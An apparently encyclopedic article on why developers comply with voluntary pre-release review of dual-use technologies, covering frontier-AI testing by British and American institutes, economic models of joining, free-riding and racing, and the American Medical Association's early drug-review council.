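# Compliance with voluntary pre-release review of dual-use technologies

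## What voluntary pre-release review is and how compliance is measured

In voluntary pre-release review, a developer lets an outside body examine a product before release, though no law requires it. The outside body may be a government agency, a scientific committee or a professional association. Such bodies have asked developers to submit medicines, food ingredients, chemicals, encryption systems, work with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

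Some of these products are dual-use technologies, which have ordinary uses but can also be used to cause serious harm deliberately. A machine that makes DNA to order helps vaccine researchers, but it could also help someone make a pathogen. With a new heart drug or a sweetener, reviewers worry mainly about accidental harm. Review schemes in the older fields are still relevant to the newer ones because some ran long enough for outsiders to count who took part and see how the schemes ended.

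The AI schemes concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models by agreement with their developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, evaluates companies' most capable models. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the companies take part voluntarily. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary dropped "safety" from the name, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).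 Below, "CAISI" refers to the office under all three names.

### Review, licensing, notification and standards

Voluntary review leaves the decision to release with the firm, whatever the reviewers find. Under licensing, a firm that releases without permission breaks the law. Soon after UK AISI was founded, techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, wrote that the institute is not a regulator and that its evaluations give early warning of harm without labelling a system "safe" or "unsafe". The White House's June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, likewise does not authorise compulsory licensing.

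Notification is less demanding than review because the firm only tells an authority what it is about to sell, and the authority need not look at the product. A product standard requires no contact with an authority. An agency or trade body publishes a rule, and firms apply it themselves. In October 2026, CAISI and two other US agencies issued something close to a standard, a set of ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the advice to developers includes limiting what their AI agents can reach and bringing in outside evaluators, but a company can adopt all ten practices without any official examining its model.

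These categories overlap. If officials answer a notification with questions and a request for data, they have begun a review. If a large customer refuses to buy anything that the reviewers have not cleared, the review works much like a licence for firms that need that customer. Some standards, such as the European Union's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme, require outside verification, but the scheme's verifiers examine a firm's sites and management system rather than new products before they go on sale.

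Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, sorted voluntary schemes by how far the state takes part. In unilateral commitments, firms act on their own; in public voluntary schemes, they accept terms an agency has written; and in negotiated agreements, they bargain with the authorities. Pre-release review can arise from any of these, but a unilateral commitment qualifies only if the firm lets an outsider review the technology. This condition is demanding, since Börkey and Lévêque found that typical industry initiatives had no provisions for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

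### The steps of a review

Any scheme has roughly the same sequence, and a firm can fall short at nearly every point in it.

1. Someone decides which products the scheme covers. The rule may be a list, a test score or a judgement. A developer that applies the rule to its own product can conclude that the product falls just outside, and no one else need learn that the question came up.
2. The developer submits the product. It can also hold the product back, submit it too late to matter, or hand over an early version that differs from the one customers will get.
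3. Reviewers examine the product. They depend on the developer for a working copy, for test data and for staff who answer questions, and a developer can be stingy with all of these, or with time.
4. Reviewers report what they found. Most of the mistakes here are theirs to make, though a developer may dispute a finding or, if the agreement gives it a say over publication, keep the finding private.
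5. The developer responds. It can correct a fault, restrict sales, withdraw the product, or do nothing.
6. The developer releases the product. It can do so before the findings arrive, or alter the product afterwards, so that what is on sale is no longer what the reviewers saw.

Failures at the start of this sequence are the hardest to detect because a product that never reaches the reviewers leaves no record with them. These failures become known only when someone discloses them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that in September 2026 UK AISI published a letter stating that, according to the AI company Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. UK AISI regularly evaluates Anthropic's models, so the company had left one of its most capable products out of a scheme it takes part in.

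That may not count as non-compliance by Anthropic, because the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. A count of submissions would show that the model was missing, but not why.

### Participation, submission, coverage and correction

People who say that "most firms comply" with a voluntary scheme may mean any of several quantities. An invented example shows how much these can differ.

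Ten developers make products that a scheme is meant to cover, and eight of them join. In one year the ten developers release 100 risky products, 60 of them from members. The members submit 54 of those 60 for review. Reviewers find faults in 30, and the developers correct 27 of those.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Firms that join, divided by firms that could join | 8 of 10, or 80% |
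| Submission | Risky products that members submit, divided by risky products that members release | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Coverage | Risky products that reviewers examine, divided by all risky products, including those of firms outside the scheme | 54 of 100, or 54% |
| Correction | Products that firms correct, divided by products in which reviewers find faults | 27 of 30, or 90% |

Compliance is the degree to which firms that joined the scheme meet its terms, which normally means submitting products, waiting for the findings and acting on them. The figures for submission and correction each measure one part of this. Waiting has to be measured separately, as the share of submitted products that firms kept off the market until the review was over. The example assumes that every firm waited.

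So three of the four results are 80% or better, and 46 of the 100 products went on sale unseen. Forty came from the two firms that stayed out and six from members that held something back. The arithmetic behind this is short:

coverage = members' share of all risky products × submission rate = 60% × 90% = 54%

That formula does not include participation. If the same eight firms had made 95 of the 100 products, coverage would have been 85.5%, and if they had made 30, it would have been 27%, with participation at 80% in both cases. The members' share of the risky output is what matters, and a count of firms is a poor guide to it in an industry where a few companies make most of the products.

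The example gives only a range for the share of all faulty products that the scheme corrected. That share is 90% (27 of 30) if none of the 46 unseen products had a fault, and 36% (27 of 76) if all of them did. If the unseen products were faulty at the same rate as the reviewed ones, it is a little under half. These figures assume that the reviewers missed no faults in the products they saw. Nobody can narrow the range using only the scheme's own files. The six products that members withheld are a particular concern, because a firm has most reason to withhold a product when it expects a bad result.

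High coverage can mean little if a scheme's requirements are weak. Börkey and Lévêque compared two national versions of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental programme. The French version had 360 signatories, which together had 90% of the industry's turnover, a better measure of coverage than the number of firms. But its codes of practice were only recommendations, firms reported on themselves, and the two researchers expected it to have little effect. Canada's codes were stricter, and after 1993 a team of four assessed each plant, with two members from elsewhere in the industry and two from outside it, one of them a local resident. Canadian firms that fell short risked expulsion from the trade association, although it had expelled none by 1998.

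A demanding scheme may also attract fewer members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese found that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screened applicants more strictly for voluntary programmes that offered larger rewards, and that programmes with stricter screening had lower participation. High participation may therefore mean either that firms take the risk seriously or that joining requires nothing of them.

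The remaining term, lapse, means the end of a scheme through disuse, abandonment or expiry. A scheme replaced by law has not lapsed, as with the British committee that reviewed new drugs until a statute took over the task. A short break is not a lapse either, such as UK AISI's trouble over access, which lasted 17 days according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Slow decline is harder to classify. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An office in that state still exists and may still test models, so an outsider would struggle to say when its scheme lapsed, if it ever does.

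### What "voluntary" can mean

The definition at the start requires only that no law compels the firm. That leaves room for very different situations.

In the mildest schemes, a firm that refuses loses only the benefits of joining. Börkey and Lévêque describe public schemes as "take-it-or-leave-it options for firms", and firms sometimes decline. For example, industry opposed the criteria that the European Commission set for an eco-label on detergents and cosmetics, and the label did not appear on the products. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* warned that AI developers could also face criticism if they decline pre-release testing and a model then proves harmful to national security.

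A firm faces more pressure to accept review when a gatekeeper takes an interest in the matter. A gatekeeper is a party whose consent the firm needs in order to sell, such as a buyer, an insurer, a scientific journal or an export authority. The firm can still refuse the review, but the gatekeeper can then withhold its consent.

Firms may also comply because they expect refusal to bring a binding rule, a sanction or the use of an existing legal power. The Canadian chemical industry began Responsible Care after a run of major accidents in Canada and abroad, when it feared new national legislation and local restrictions on its plants. French firms adopted their version with no recent major accident and no law in view, and Börkey and Lévêque attribute much of the difference between the two programmes to this contrast. Coglianese and Nash drew a similar conclusion from a wider set of programmes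 in *Motivating without Mandates*, where they argue that the most effective ones rest on community pressure and the threat of regulation. They added that studies that detect any effect on firms' behaviour generally find a small one, so a background threat may not change that behaviour much.

At the far end, the body making the request already has a power it has chosen not to use. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the June 2026 order "voluntary in form", which hints at doubt that it is voluntary in practice. A developer who receives a request from Washington knows that the same government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in 2026, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. UK AISI, by contrast, cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill,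 as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

The US and UK governments' requests conflicted in September 2026, when the White House asked for models to go to US agencies first. British ministers never confirmed that UK AISI had lost all access, but they had to lobby the US government to secure it. Both countries call their arrangements voluntary, but a company considering a refusal would be unwise to treat them alike.

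### What the evidence can show

There are several kinds of evidence on compliance, each with different limits. Economic theory can show which motives would be enough to make a firm submit, given stated assumptions, but not which motive moved a particular firm. Case histories give the order of events and sometimes the reasons people gave at the time. They cannot show what would have happened without the threat of a law, and historians tend to pick memorable cases.

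An agency knows how many products firms submitted for review but often does not know how many they should have submitted. It can therefore report submissions for years without knowing what share of the relevant products they cover. Firms' own reports may also be biased. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who studied the EPA's 33/50 programme on toxic emissions, cite evidence that companies bias their voluntary disclosures about greenhouse gases. They expected the same of other pollutants, so they measured emissions with data that firms are legally required to report.

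Selection effects, which are differences between members and non-members that existed before they chose whether to join, can distort comparisons of the two groups. Suppose that inspectors find faults in 10% of members' products and 30% of non-members', and that the figures were the same the year before the scheme began. The scheme did not cause that gap. Selection can also make a useful scheme look useless, if firms with poor records join to improve their image. In a study of two US climate programmes, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih noted that without a randomised experiment the decision to join may be correlated with the outcomes, and they tested how much their estimates changed under different assumptions about that decision. A review, *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, lists self-selection, scarce data and poor credibility among the reasons why people have tended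 to overstate what such programmes achieve.

Covert tests avoid several of these problems. A researcher poses as a customer, places an order that a careful firm should stop, and sees whether the firm stops it. The main strength of this method is that the firm does not know it is being watched. But it works only for behaviour that an outsider can trigger, so it cannot show whether an AI company kept a model from government testers.

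Researchers also score AI companies by comparing their published promises with the public record. A company that keeps a promise in private scores badly, and one that publishes a lot may score better than it deserves. Government reviews of AI models are the most direct evidence on frontier AI, but also the most limited. They go back only a few years, and outsiders learn about them mostly from what the agencies and companies choose to release.

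## Models of why a firm submits to a review it may refuse

A developer that submits a product for review gives up time and some control, and risks an outsider finding something wrong. Most theory on why firms accept this without a legal duty comes from economists and political scientists who studied pollution, on which governments and firms have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements since the early 1990s. Their models need some adjusting to fit product review.

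### The joining condition

The following inequality is a teaching simplification. None of the published models takes exactly this form, but most of their arguments concern one or another of its terms. A profit-seeking firm joins a review scheme if

c + m × t + e < b + Δp × K

where

- c is the cost of the review itself, mostly staff time and test copies;
- m is the profit the firm loses per day of delay, and t is the number of days;
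- e is the expected loss from a bad finding;
- b is the benefit the firm gets from gatekeepers and reputation by joining;
- Δp is the fall in the chance of a binding rule that this firm's joining causes;
- K is what that rule would cost the firm.

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, the review costs 5, each day of delay costs 10, and the review lasts 30 days. The firm sees a 20% chance of a finding that would cost it 225, so e is 45. The left side is 5 + 300 + 45 = 350. If b is 100, the background threat must be worth at least the remaining 250. A binding rule would cost the firm 2,000, so the firm joins only if Δp is at least 250 / 2,000, or 12.5 percentage points.

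Δp is the amount by which this one firm's actions change the chance of a law, not the chance itself. If nothing the firm does will change the outcome, Δp is zero even when a law is almost certain.

The number of firms therefore matters. Suppose the chance of a binding rule is 80% if nobody joins and 10% if everybody does, and that it falls by the same amount with each firm that joins. In an industry of five firms, each one that joins lowers the chance by 14 points, just over the 12.5 needed to make joining worthwhile. In an industry of fifty, each lowers it by only 1.4 points, which is worth 28 to a firm that would pay a net 250 to join. All fifty therefore refuse, even though each would save an expected 1,400 for that 250 if they all joined. This is free-riding, in which each firm wants the lower chance of a binding rule but wants the others to pay for it.

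In the same example, delay accounts for 300 of the 350, so much depends on the reviewers' speed. If they finish in five days, the left side falls to 100, which b already covers, and even the slightest effect on the chance of a law would make the firm join. A government that can't make a credible threat might therefore do better to hire more reviewers.

A firm that expects a bad result is less willing to submit to review. If it thinks a bad finding is 80% likely, e rises to 180 and the required Δp rises to 19.25 points, so the firm refuses review even in the industry of five.

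### Agreements under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who bargain while a legislature might act. They found that with a single firm, some agreement that benefits both sides always exists. This is because the threat depends on that firm alone, so if its agreement settles the matter, Δp equals the full chance of a law. At a 30% chance of a rule that costs 2,000, the firm will accept any terms that cost it less than 600. At 10%, it will accept only terms that cost less than 200, so it will refuse the scheme with a net cost of 250 but could still accept a weaker one.

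In this model, the threat of legislation determines how much the firm concedes, and the firm generally concedes more when a law is more likely. Segerson and Miceli add that if a law is likely enough, the firm can end up conceding as much as is best for society, though this is not guaranteed. When several firms are involved, free-riding makes any agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that a scheme can still meet its target with free-riders in it. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units and earn $100 minus the square of the number of units they cut. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't get there on their own. If both join, each cuts 2 units. If only one joins, it must cut all 4. If neither joins, each cuts 2 units in response to the tax and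 pays $32 on the rest.

| Profits (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

Firm 1 does better to stay out if firm 2 joins (100 against 96) and to join if firm 2 stays out (84 against 64). The stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one firm joins and the other stays out. In both, the industry meets the target and both firms are better off than under the tax, but the cuts cost more in total than they would have under the tax because one firm makes all of them.

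Dawson and Segerson get a similar result for larger industries, where the scheme holds even though some firms free-ride. The outcome differs from the fifty-firm example because the threat is different. Their regulator has a fixed target and is certain to impose the tax if the industry misses it. Each firm that joins knows that the scheme would fail without it, so its Δp is 100 points. In the fifty-firm example, the legislature responds to a general impression, which a single refusal barely changes. A government that wants a large industry to join would therefore do well to announce a numerical target.

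The target also needs to be chosen carefully. When Dawson and Segerson tightened it from 16 units to 12, the lone participant's profit fell to 36, the same as it would earn under the tax. A third stable outcome then appeared, in which no firm joins.

The pollution models fit product review badly in one respect. A tonne of emissions counts the same whichever firm cuts it, so one firm can make up for another by cutting more, but extra review of one firm's product does not make a rival's unreviewed product safer. If the review is meant to catch the one product in a hundred that could cause a disaster, a scheme that only some firms join may fail even if it is stable.

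### Forestalling a law, and the case of the middling threat

Campaigning for a law takes money and time. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) theorises that firms can therefore prevent a law by voluntarily conceding most of what it would require, because the remainder isn't worth a campaign. The paper also finds that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose. It measures that threat by membership of conservation groups, which is a debatable proxy because people who join such groups may also put pressure on firms as customers or neighbours.

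Most writers on the subject concluded that voluntary schemes need a strong threat behind them. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, disputed this with a model simple enough to work through. An industry can cut pollution by an amount z at a cost of z². A campaign group values each unit of cuts at 1. A law, if it passes, will require cuts of 0.5. The group must spend k to get a bill proposed, and the bill then passes with probability p. The group stays at home if the industry has already made cuts V so large that the expected gain from the campaign, p × (0.5 − V), is less than k. The industry therefore needs to offer

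V = 0.5 − k / p

which costs it V². If it offers nothing, its expected cost is p × 0.25. With k set at 0.05 (an invented value), the comparison comes out like this:

| Chance that the bill passes | Cuts needed to forestall it | Cost of those cuts | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Acts |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Does nothing |
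| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Acts |

If the campaign has a 10% chance of success or less, the group wouldn't campaign even if the industry did nothing. At 15%, a small concession is enough to deter it. From about 17% to about 75%, with this value of k, a concession large enough to stop the campaign costs the industry more than risking the law. At 90%, the industry will probably face the law anyway, and it gets slightly lighter terms by moving first.

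The model treats an industry as one decision-maker, so it excludes free-riding. With many firms, the middle range in which a law is likely enough to stop voluntary action would presumably be wider. But the model still conflicts directly with Segerson and Miceli's, in which raising the probability of a law from 15% to 50% increases voluntary action rather than ending it.

Lyon and Maxwell found that firms sometimes take more voluntary action than they otherwise would, as a kind of insurance, when they don't know how much a campaign would cost their opponents. They offer this as an explanation for voluntary action when no law is expected. Their example is the Chicago Climate Exchange, whose 28 large member companies promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2006 while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits.

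These models take the probability of a law as given, but firms also lobby. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models that probability as the result of a political contest. A firm can then spend money fighting the bill, an option the joining condition leaves out. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may set up public voluntary schemes because opponents have already made stronger measures politically impossible. If so, the launch of such a scheme may indicate that there is no legislative threat behind it.

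### Clubs and gatekeepers

When a threat of legislation against a whole industry recedes, firms outside the scheme benefit too, whereas a gatekeeper's approval benefits only members. Suppose a product's main buyers refuse to buy it unreviewed, and that this raises b from 100 to 400. The firm then joins regardless of what the legislature does or how many firms the industry has.

The political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, base a general account of voluntary schemes on benefits of this kind. They treat a scheme as a club in the economist's sense: its members share a benefit, one member's use of it leaves no less for the others, and the club can exclude outsiders from it. The benefit here is a good reputation. Customers, lenders and regulators would like to reward careful firms but can't tell which they are, and membership lets them identify these firms.

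Their main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how firms manage their environmental effects. Firms are more likely to adopt it if their country exports to countries where it is widely adopted, as one would expect if foreign customers act as gatekeepers. Regulators can also act as gatekeepers, even when they say they won't. The EPA said it would not give members of its 33/50 programme special treatment, but Potoski and Prakash report that Innes and Sam (2008) found inspection rates fell by 6.6% for members and rose by 8% for firms that stayed out.

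Strict club rules deter some firms, as Coglianese found with the EPA's programmes, but make membership more valuable to those that join. A larger club is better known, but once every firm belongs, membership no longer identifies the careful ones. Prakash and Potoski found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 appealed most to firms with middling environmental records, and less to those with the best or worst records. This suggests that a club may not attract the firms that pose the greatest risk.

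Firms also have to trust the sponsor not to tighten the rules once they have spent money on joining and would lose by leaving. A developer that agreed to a 30-day review can't be sure it will still be 30 days next year. The International Organization for Standardization deals with this by requiring any amendment to its rules to win approval from two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting and three-quarters of all the members that vote.

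A firm that has joined can still withhold an awkward product and keep the benefits of membership. In the earlier example of the five-firm industry, membership brings the firm 100 from gatekeepers and reputation and 280 from the reduced threat (14% of 2,000), or 380 in all. Submitting the product costs 350, so the firm gains 30 if it joins and submits. If it joins and withholds the product, it saves the 350 and keeps the 380 unless someone finds out. Even if it would lose the whole 380 on discovery, it does better by submitting only when the chance of discovery is above 350 / 380, or about 92%. No scheme is likely to detect withheld products that reliably.

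Potoski and Prakash emphasize outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions, which they call "swords". *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 schemes, supports them by finding that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk their obligations. But swords aren't the right response to every failure. Small firms sometimes join because a customer insists, then lack the staff or knowledge to do what they promised. Potoski and Prakash suggest that these firms fail for reasons other than bad faith.

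### A reputation that rivals share

The club theory assumes that outsiders can distinguish members from non-members. King, Lenox and Barnett assumed the opposite in 2002, when they argued that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". If the public can't tell one firm's conduct from another's, any firm's accident hurts them all. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites evidence of this from the stock market. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

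Barnett and King tested the idea on the American chemical industry. Accidents at one firm did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up Responsible Care. They also point out that earlier research had found that several such schemes benefited their industries but had not found that members behaved any better, which suggests that a scheme could calm investors without making anyone safer.

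Shared reputation gives a firm a strong reason to want its rivals reviewed but a weaker one to submit its own product, because its rivals share the benefit of its good conduct. This brings back the free-rider problem. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose level depends on the worst contributor. If so, a scheme that covers 95% of firms may not protect the reputation of any of them.

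Theorists disagree about which firms would take the lead. Potoski and Prakash expect large and profitable firms to do so, because they have the most to lose from another firm's disgrace. In *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, Evans and Guinnane study common rules for groups of producers of different quality. They conclude that small and high-cost groups gain most from a common regime, and that a common reputation can form only if the groups aren't too different. By their argument, a leading firm might prefer to stay separate from the rest.

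### Escalating sanctions

A regulator's largest penalty is often too severe to use. If the regulator can respond to a late submission only by shutting the firm down, the firm knows that nothing will happen. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1995) proposes a ladder of responses, in which the regulator starts with persuasion, moves up one rung each time the firm refuses, and moves down again when it cooperates. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite called such an agency a "Benign Big Gun". It can rely on persuasion because it has a severe penalty available and, just as important, a range of milder ones.

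In the joining condition, a ladder adds several smaller, more likely penalties to a single large, uncertain one. A 50% chance of losing 500 carries the same expected loss for the firm as a 12.5% chance of losing 2,000. An industry-wide law leaves room for free-riding, but these penalties do not, because they fall on the firm that refused. A voluntary scheme might begin with a private reminder, then move to a public statement, the loss of government contracts, and finally an existing legal power, such as the export controls that Washington applied to Anthropic in June 2026.

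Braithwaite's view of rewards also conflicts with the club theory. *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite 2002) argues that punishment is more useful to regulators than reward, because firms tend to game official rewards. If so, the benefits of joining a club would also attract firms that intend to do as little as possible to earn them.

### Races between developers

The model has so far treated the cost of a day's delay as fixed, but in a race it depends on what rivals do. Suppose a day costs the firm 1 if its competitors are all waiting too. The whole review then costs 5 + 30 + 45 = 80, less than the 100 the firm gets from gatekeepers and reputation, so it joins without any threat of a law. If competitors are selling while it waits, a day costs 10 and the review costs 5 + 300 + 45 = 350, so without a threat the firm refuses. Both outcomes are stable because each firm does better by doing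 what the others do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a much harsher race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system doesn't cause a disaster. The teams also feel some enmity towards each other. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

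If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up will cut its precautions until a risky victory is no better for it than seeing the leader win, so the leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps it ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At half that enmity, the safety level doubles to 0.4.

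In this model, adding teams can make the race more dangerous, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger, because teams that know their own and each other's capabilities take more risks on average than teams that know neither. A review body that published capability scores might therefore do harm. However, the model is weak support for that conclusion, since it contains no review body and its teams can't make agreements. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, whereas rival AI companies have so far kept selling after a competitor released a better model.

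Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another to do so, gain more from joint cooperation, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by defecting, and lose more if everybody defects. A review scheme could build that trust if it let each developer confirm that its rivals were waiting too. It would do little to reduce the gain from defecting, because a developer that released without waiting would still have the market to itself for a month.

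### What the models leave out

The joining condition omits the risk of leaks, which developers worry about. If submission carries a 1% chance that someone steals a secret worth 5,000, the expected loss is 50, ten times the cost of the review. Including this loss raises the required Δp from 12.5 to 15 points, and the scheme in the five-firm industry collapses.

Competent reviewers, by contrast, can make a firm more willing to submit, because they may find a fault before its customers do. Incompetent reviewers take just as long without offering this benefit. The condition leaves the benefit out and counts only the harm a finding does to the firm. If good reviewers have a 10% chance of catching a fault that would later have cost the firm 600, that chance is worth 60, and the required Δp falls to 9.5 points.

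Professional norms are harder to quantify. Some scholars hold that firms in the same field teach one another what counts as proper conduct, and that this restrains them without audits or penalties. Potoski and Prakash describe this view as sociological. A scientist may submit an experiment for review because colleagues would think less of anyone who didn't. Counting this motive as part of b would make the condition impossible to disprove, because b could be adjusted to fit any outcome.

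### What the records could confirm or refute

Each explanation implies something about who submits and when, and a historian or a statistician could check it.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a law against the industry | Firms join as a bill advances and drift away when it dies | Submissions hold steady for years after the threat has gone |
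| Forestalling a campaign | Firms do least when the law is a toss-up | Voluntary action rises steadily with the odds of a law |
| Club or gatekeeper | Firms that sell to the demanding buyer join and others don't | Firms with no such buyer join just as often |
| Shared reputation | Schemes follow one firm's accident, and members press the laggards to join | Schemes start in quiet years, or accidents leave rivals unharmed |
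| Escalating sanctions | Firms comply after a small penalty | Firms ignore every penalty short of the largest |
| Race | Firms cut reviews short when a rival's launch is near | Waiting times don't change with rivals' launches |
| Professional norms | Firms submit at a loss, with no buyer or law in view | Submissions stop when the incentives do |

Several of these models will often be true at once. When a disaster both damages the industry's reputation and prompts a bill, a review scheme that begins a year later fits both the reputation theory and the threat theory. Distinguishing them requires cases in which one cause changed and the other didn't, such as a bill that failed while the public was still angry, or a buyer that stopped demanding review while the legislature was still considering a law.

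## Case histories from medicines: British and American review before it was law

Medicines provide two long-running examples of voluntary review, in which firms faced different pressures. In the United States, a doctors' association reviewed drugs and controlled the advertising space that makers wanted in its journal. In Britain, a government committee with no legal powers reviewed new drugs while ministers openly prepared a law.

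### The American Medical Association's list

In 1905 the trustees of the American Medical Association (AMA), the national body for US doctors, created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Its first aim was to stop makers of proprietary (brand-name) medicines from lying about the contents. Simmons (1905), who edited the AMA's journal, announced the Council to other medical journals in *Letter from Chicago*. He called it technically an adviser on his journal's advertising pages, but added that it would judge products whether or not anyone wanted to advertise them, and would list those it approved in a book called *New and Nonofficial Remedies*.

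The Council's secretary set out its ten rules in an article for doctors, Puckner (1919), *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future*. A maker had to give the product's exact composition for publication, along with a method a chemist could use to check it. It also had to disclose any patent claims, tell the truth about where the product came from, and print the amounts of any poisonous ingredients on the label. The AMA set up a laboratory to check what makers told it.

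Most of the other rules dealt with how firms sold their products. The Council turned down drugs with exaggerated claims or misleading names, drugs with no therapeutic value, and most drugs that firms advertised to the public. It exempted antiseptics and non-medicinal foods from the advertising rule. When a seller of liquid petrolatum, a laxative, objected, the Council considered exempting simple laxatives too but decided against it.

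Acceptance usually lasted three years, after which the Council examined the product again. Before refusing a product, the Council told the maker what was wrong and gave it a chance to correct the faults, which was possible unless the product was worthless. If the maker couldn't or wouldn't comply, the Council published its objections in the AMA's journal. The AMA also collected these reports in a book, *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, which reached at least nine editions.

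Publishing refusals would normally discourage firms from submitting doubtful products, because it raises the expected loss from a bad finding in the joining condition. The Council countered this by examining the more important and widely promoted products even when nobody had asked it to. A maker that stayed away could therefore still receive a bad report, and keeping its formula secret was itself a ground for refusal.

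### How far the advertising lever reached

The AMA refused to advertise any product that failed its councils' standards, which gave makers a clear commercial reason to submit their products for review. Fishbein, who succeeded Simmons as editor and so was not a neutral source, called this refusal "absolutely consistent" in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*.

Other journals had no obligation to follow the AMA, and some openly declined. *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry* (1907), an editorial in the *Journal-Record*, insisted on the journal's right to choose its own advertisements. In the same period, the AMA asked the whole medical press to refuse advertisements for remedies that the Council hadn't passed. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) rejected the request on behalf of independent journals and predicted that even the state medical societies'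 journals would not follow it very widely. These editors stood to lose money by turning away drug advertisements.

The objections are still evidence that the pressure worked on some firms. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) compared the Council's approval to a trade union's label and accused it of planning a boycott. The AMA had said when it founded the Council that a product's absence from the list should not count against it, but by 1907 a Californian medical journal was telling doctors to regard unlisted products with suspicion. *After All, What?!* (1910), another attack on the AMA, complained that many manufacturers now thought they had to "stand in" with the Association to stay in business.

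Puckner was less confident. He wrote that some respected firms earned doctors' trust by selling high-quality ordinary drugs, but also sold branded products that broke the Council's rules. Some of those products had real medical value, but the firms made more money by exaggerating it than they would have by gaining the Council's acceptance. A count of participating firms would not have shown these violations.

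He also thought the Council was losing doctors' attention to the drug makers. It published its objections to a drug once, while the maker repeated its claims in advertisements, in its own magazines and through travelling salesmen. One example was Venarsen, an arsenic compound. Its maker described the composition so vaguely that some doctors injected it into patients' veins, believing it resembled salvarsan, an established arsenic drug, but it contained arsenic in a form that Puckner called notoriously inactive.

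Puckner gave no totals for acceptances or refusals, so his account can't show what share of the market the Council covered. He reported that fewer products than before broke the rule against indirect advertising to the public, which often took the form of a list of diseases on the label. He suggested that makers may have feared doctors' resentment, or may have been responding to an amendment to the federal Food and Drugs Act that made them legally responsible for such claims. The effects of review are therefore hard to separate from those of the law, even though a private body ran this scheme through private pressure.

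The lever also affected the AMA. Fishbein stressed that no manufacturer could pay for an examination and that the Association's publications, chiefly its journal, covered the cost. But makers of accepted products then bought advertising space in that journal. Drug advertisements paid a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses after 1924, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, a University of Alabama exhibition on the journal's advertising. The Association also ran a Committee on Foods, which gave its Seal of Acceptance to products such as infant formula. The committee required formula makers to advertise only to the medical profession, and the AMA's journal was one of the main places to do so. A reviewer that earns money from the products it accepts has a reason to accept more of them, even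 if no individual maker pays for a verdict.

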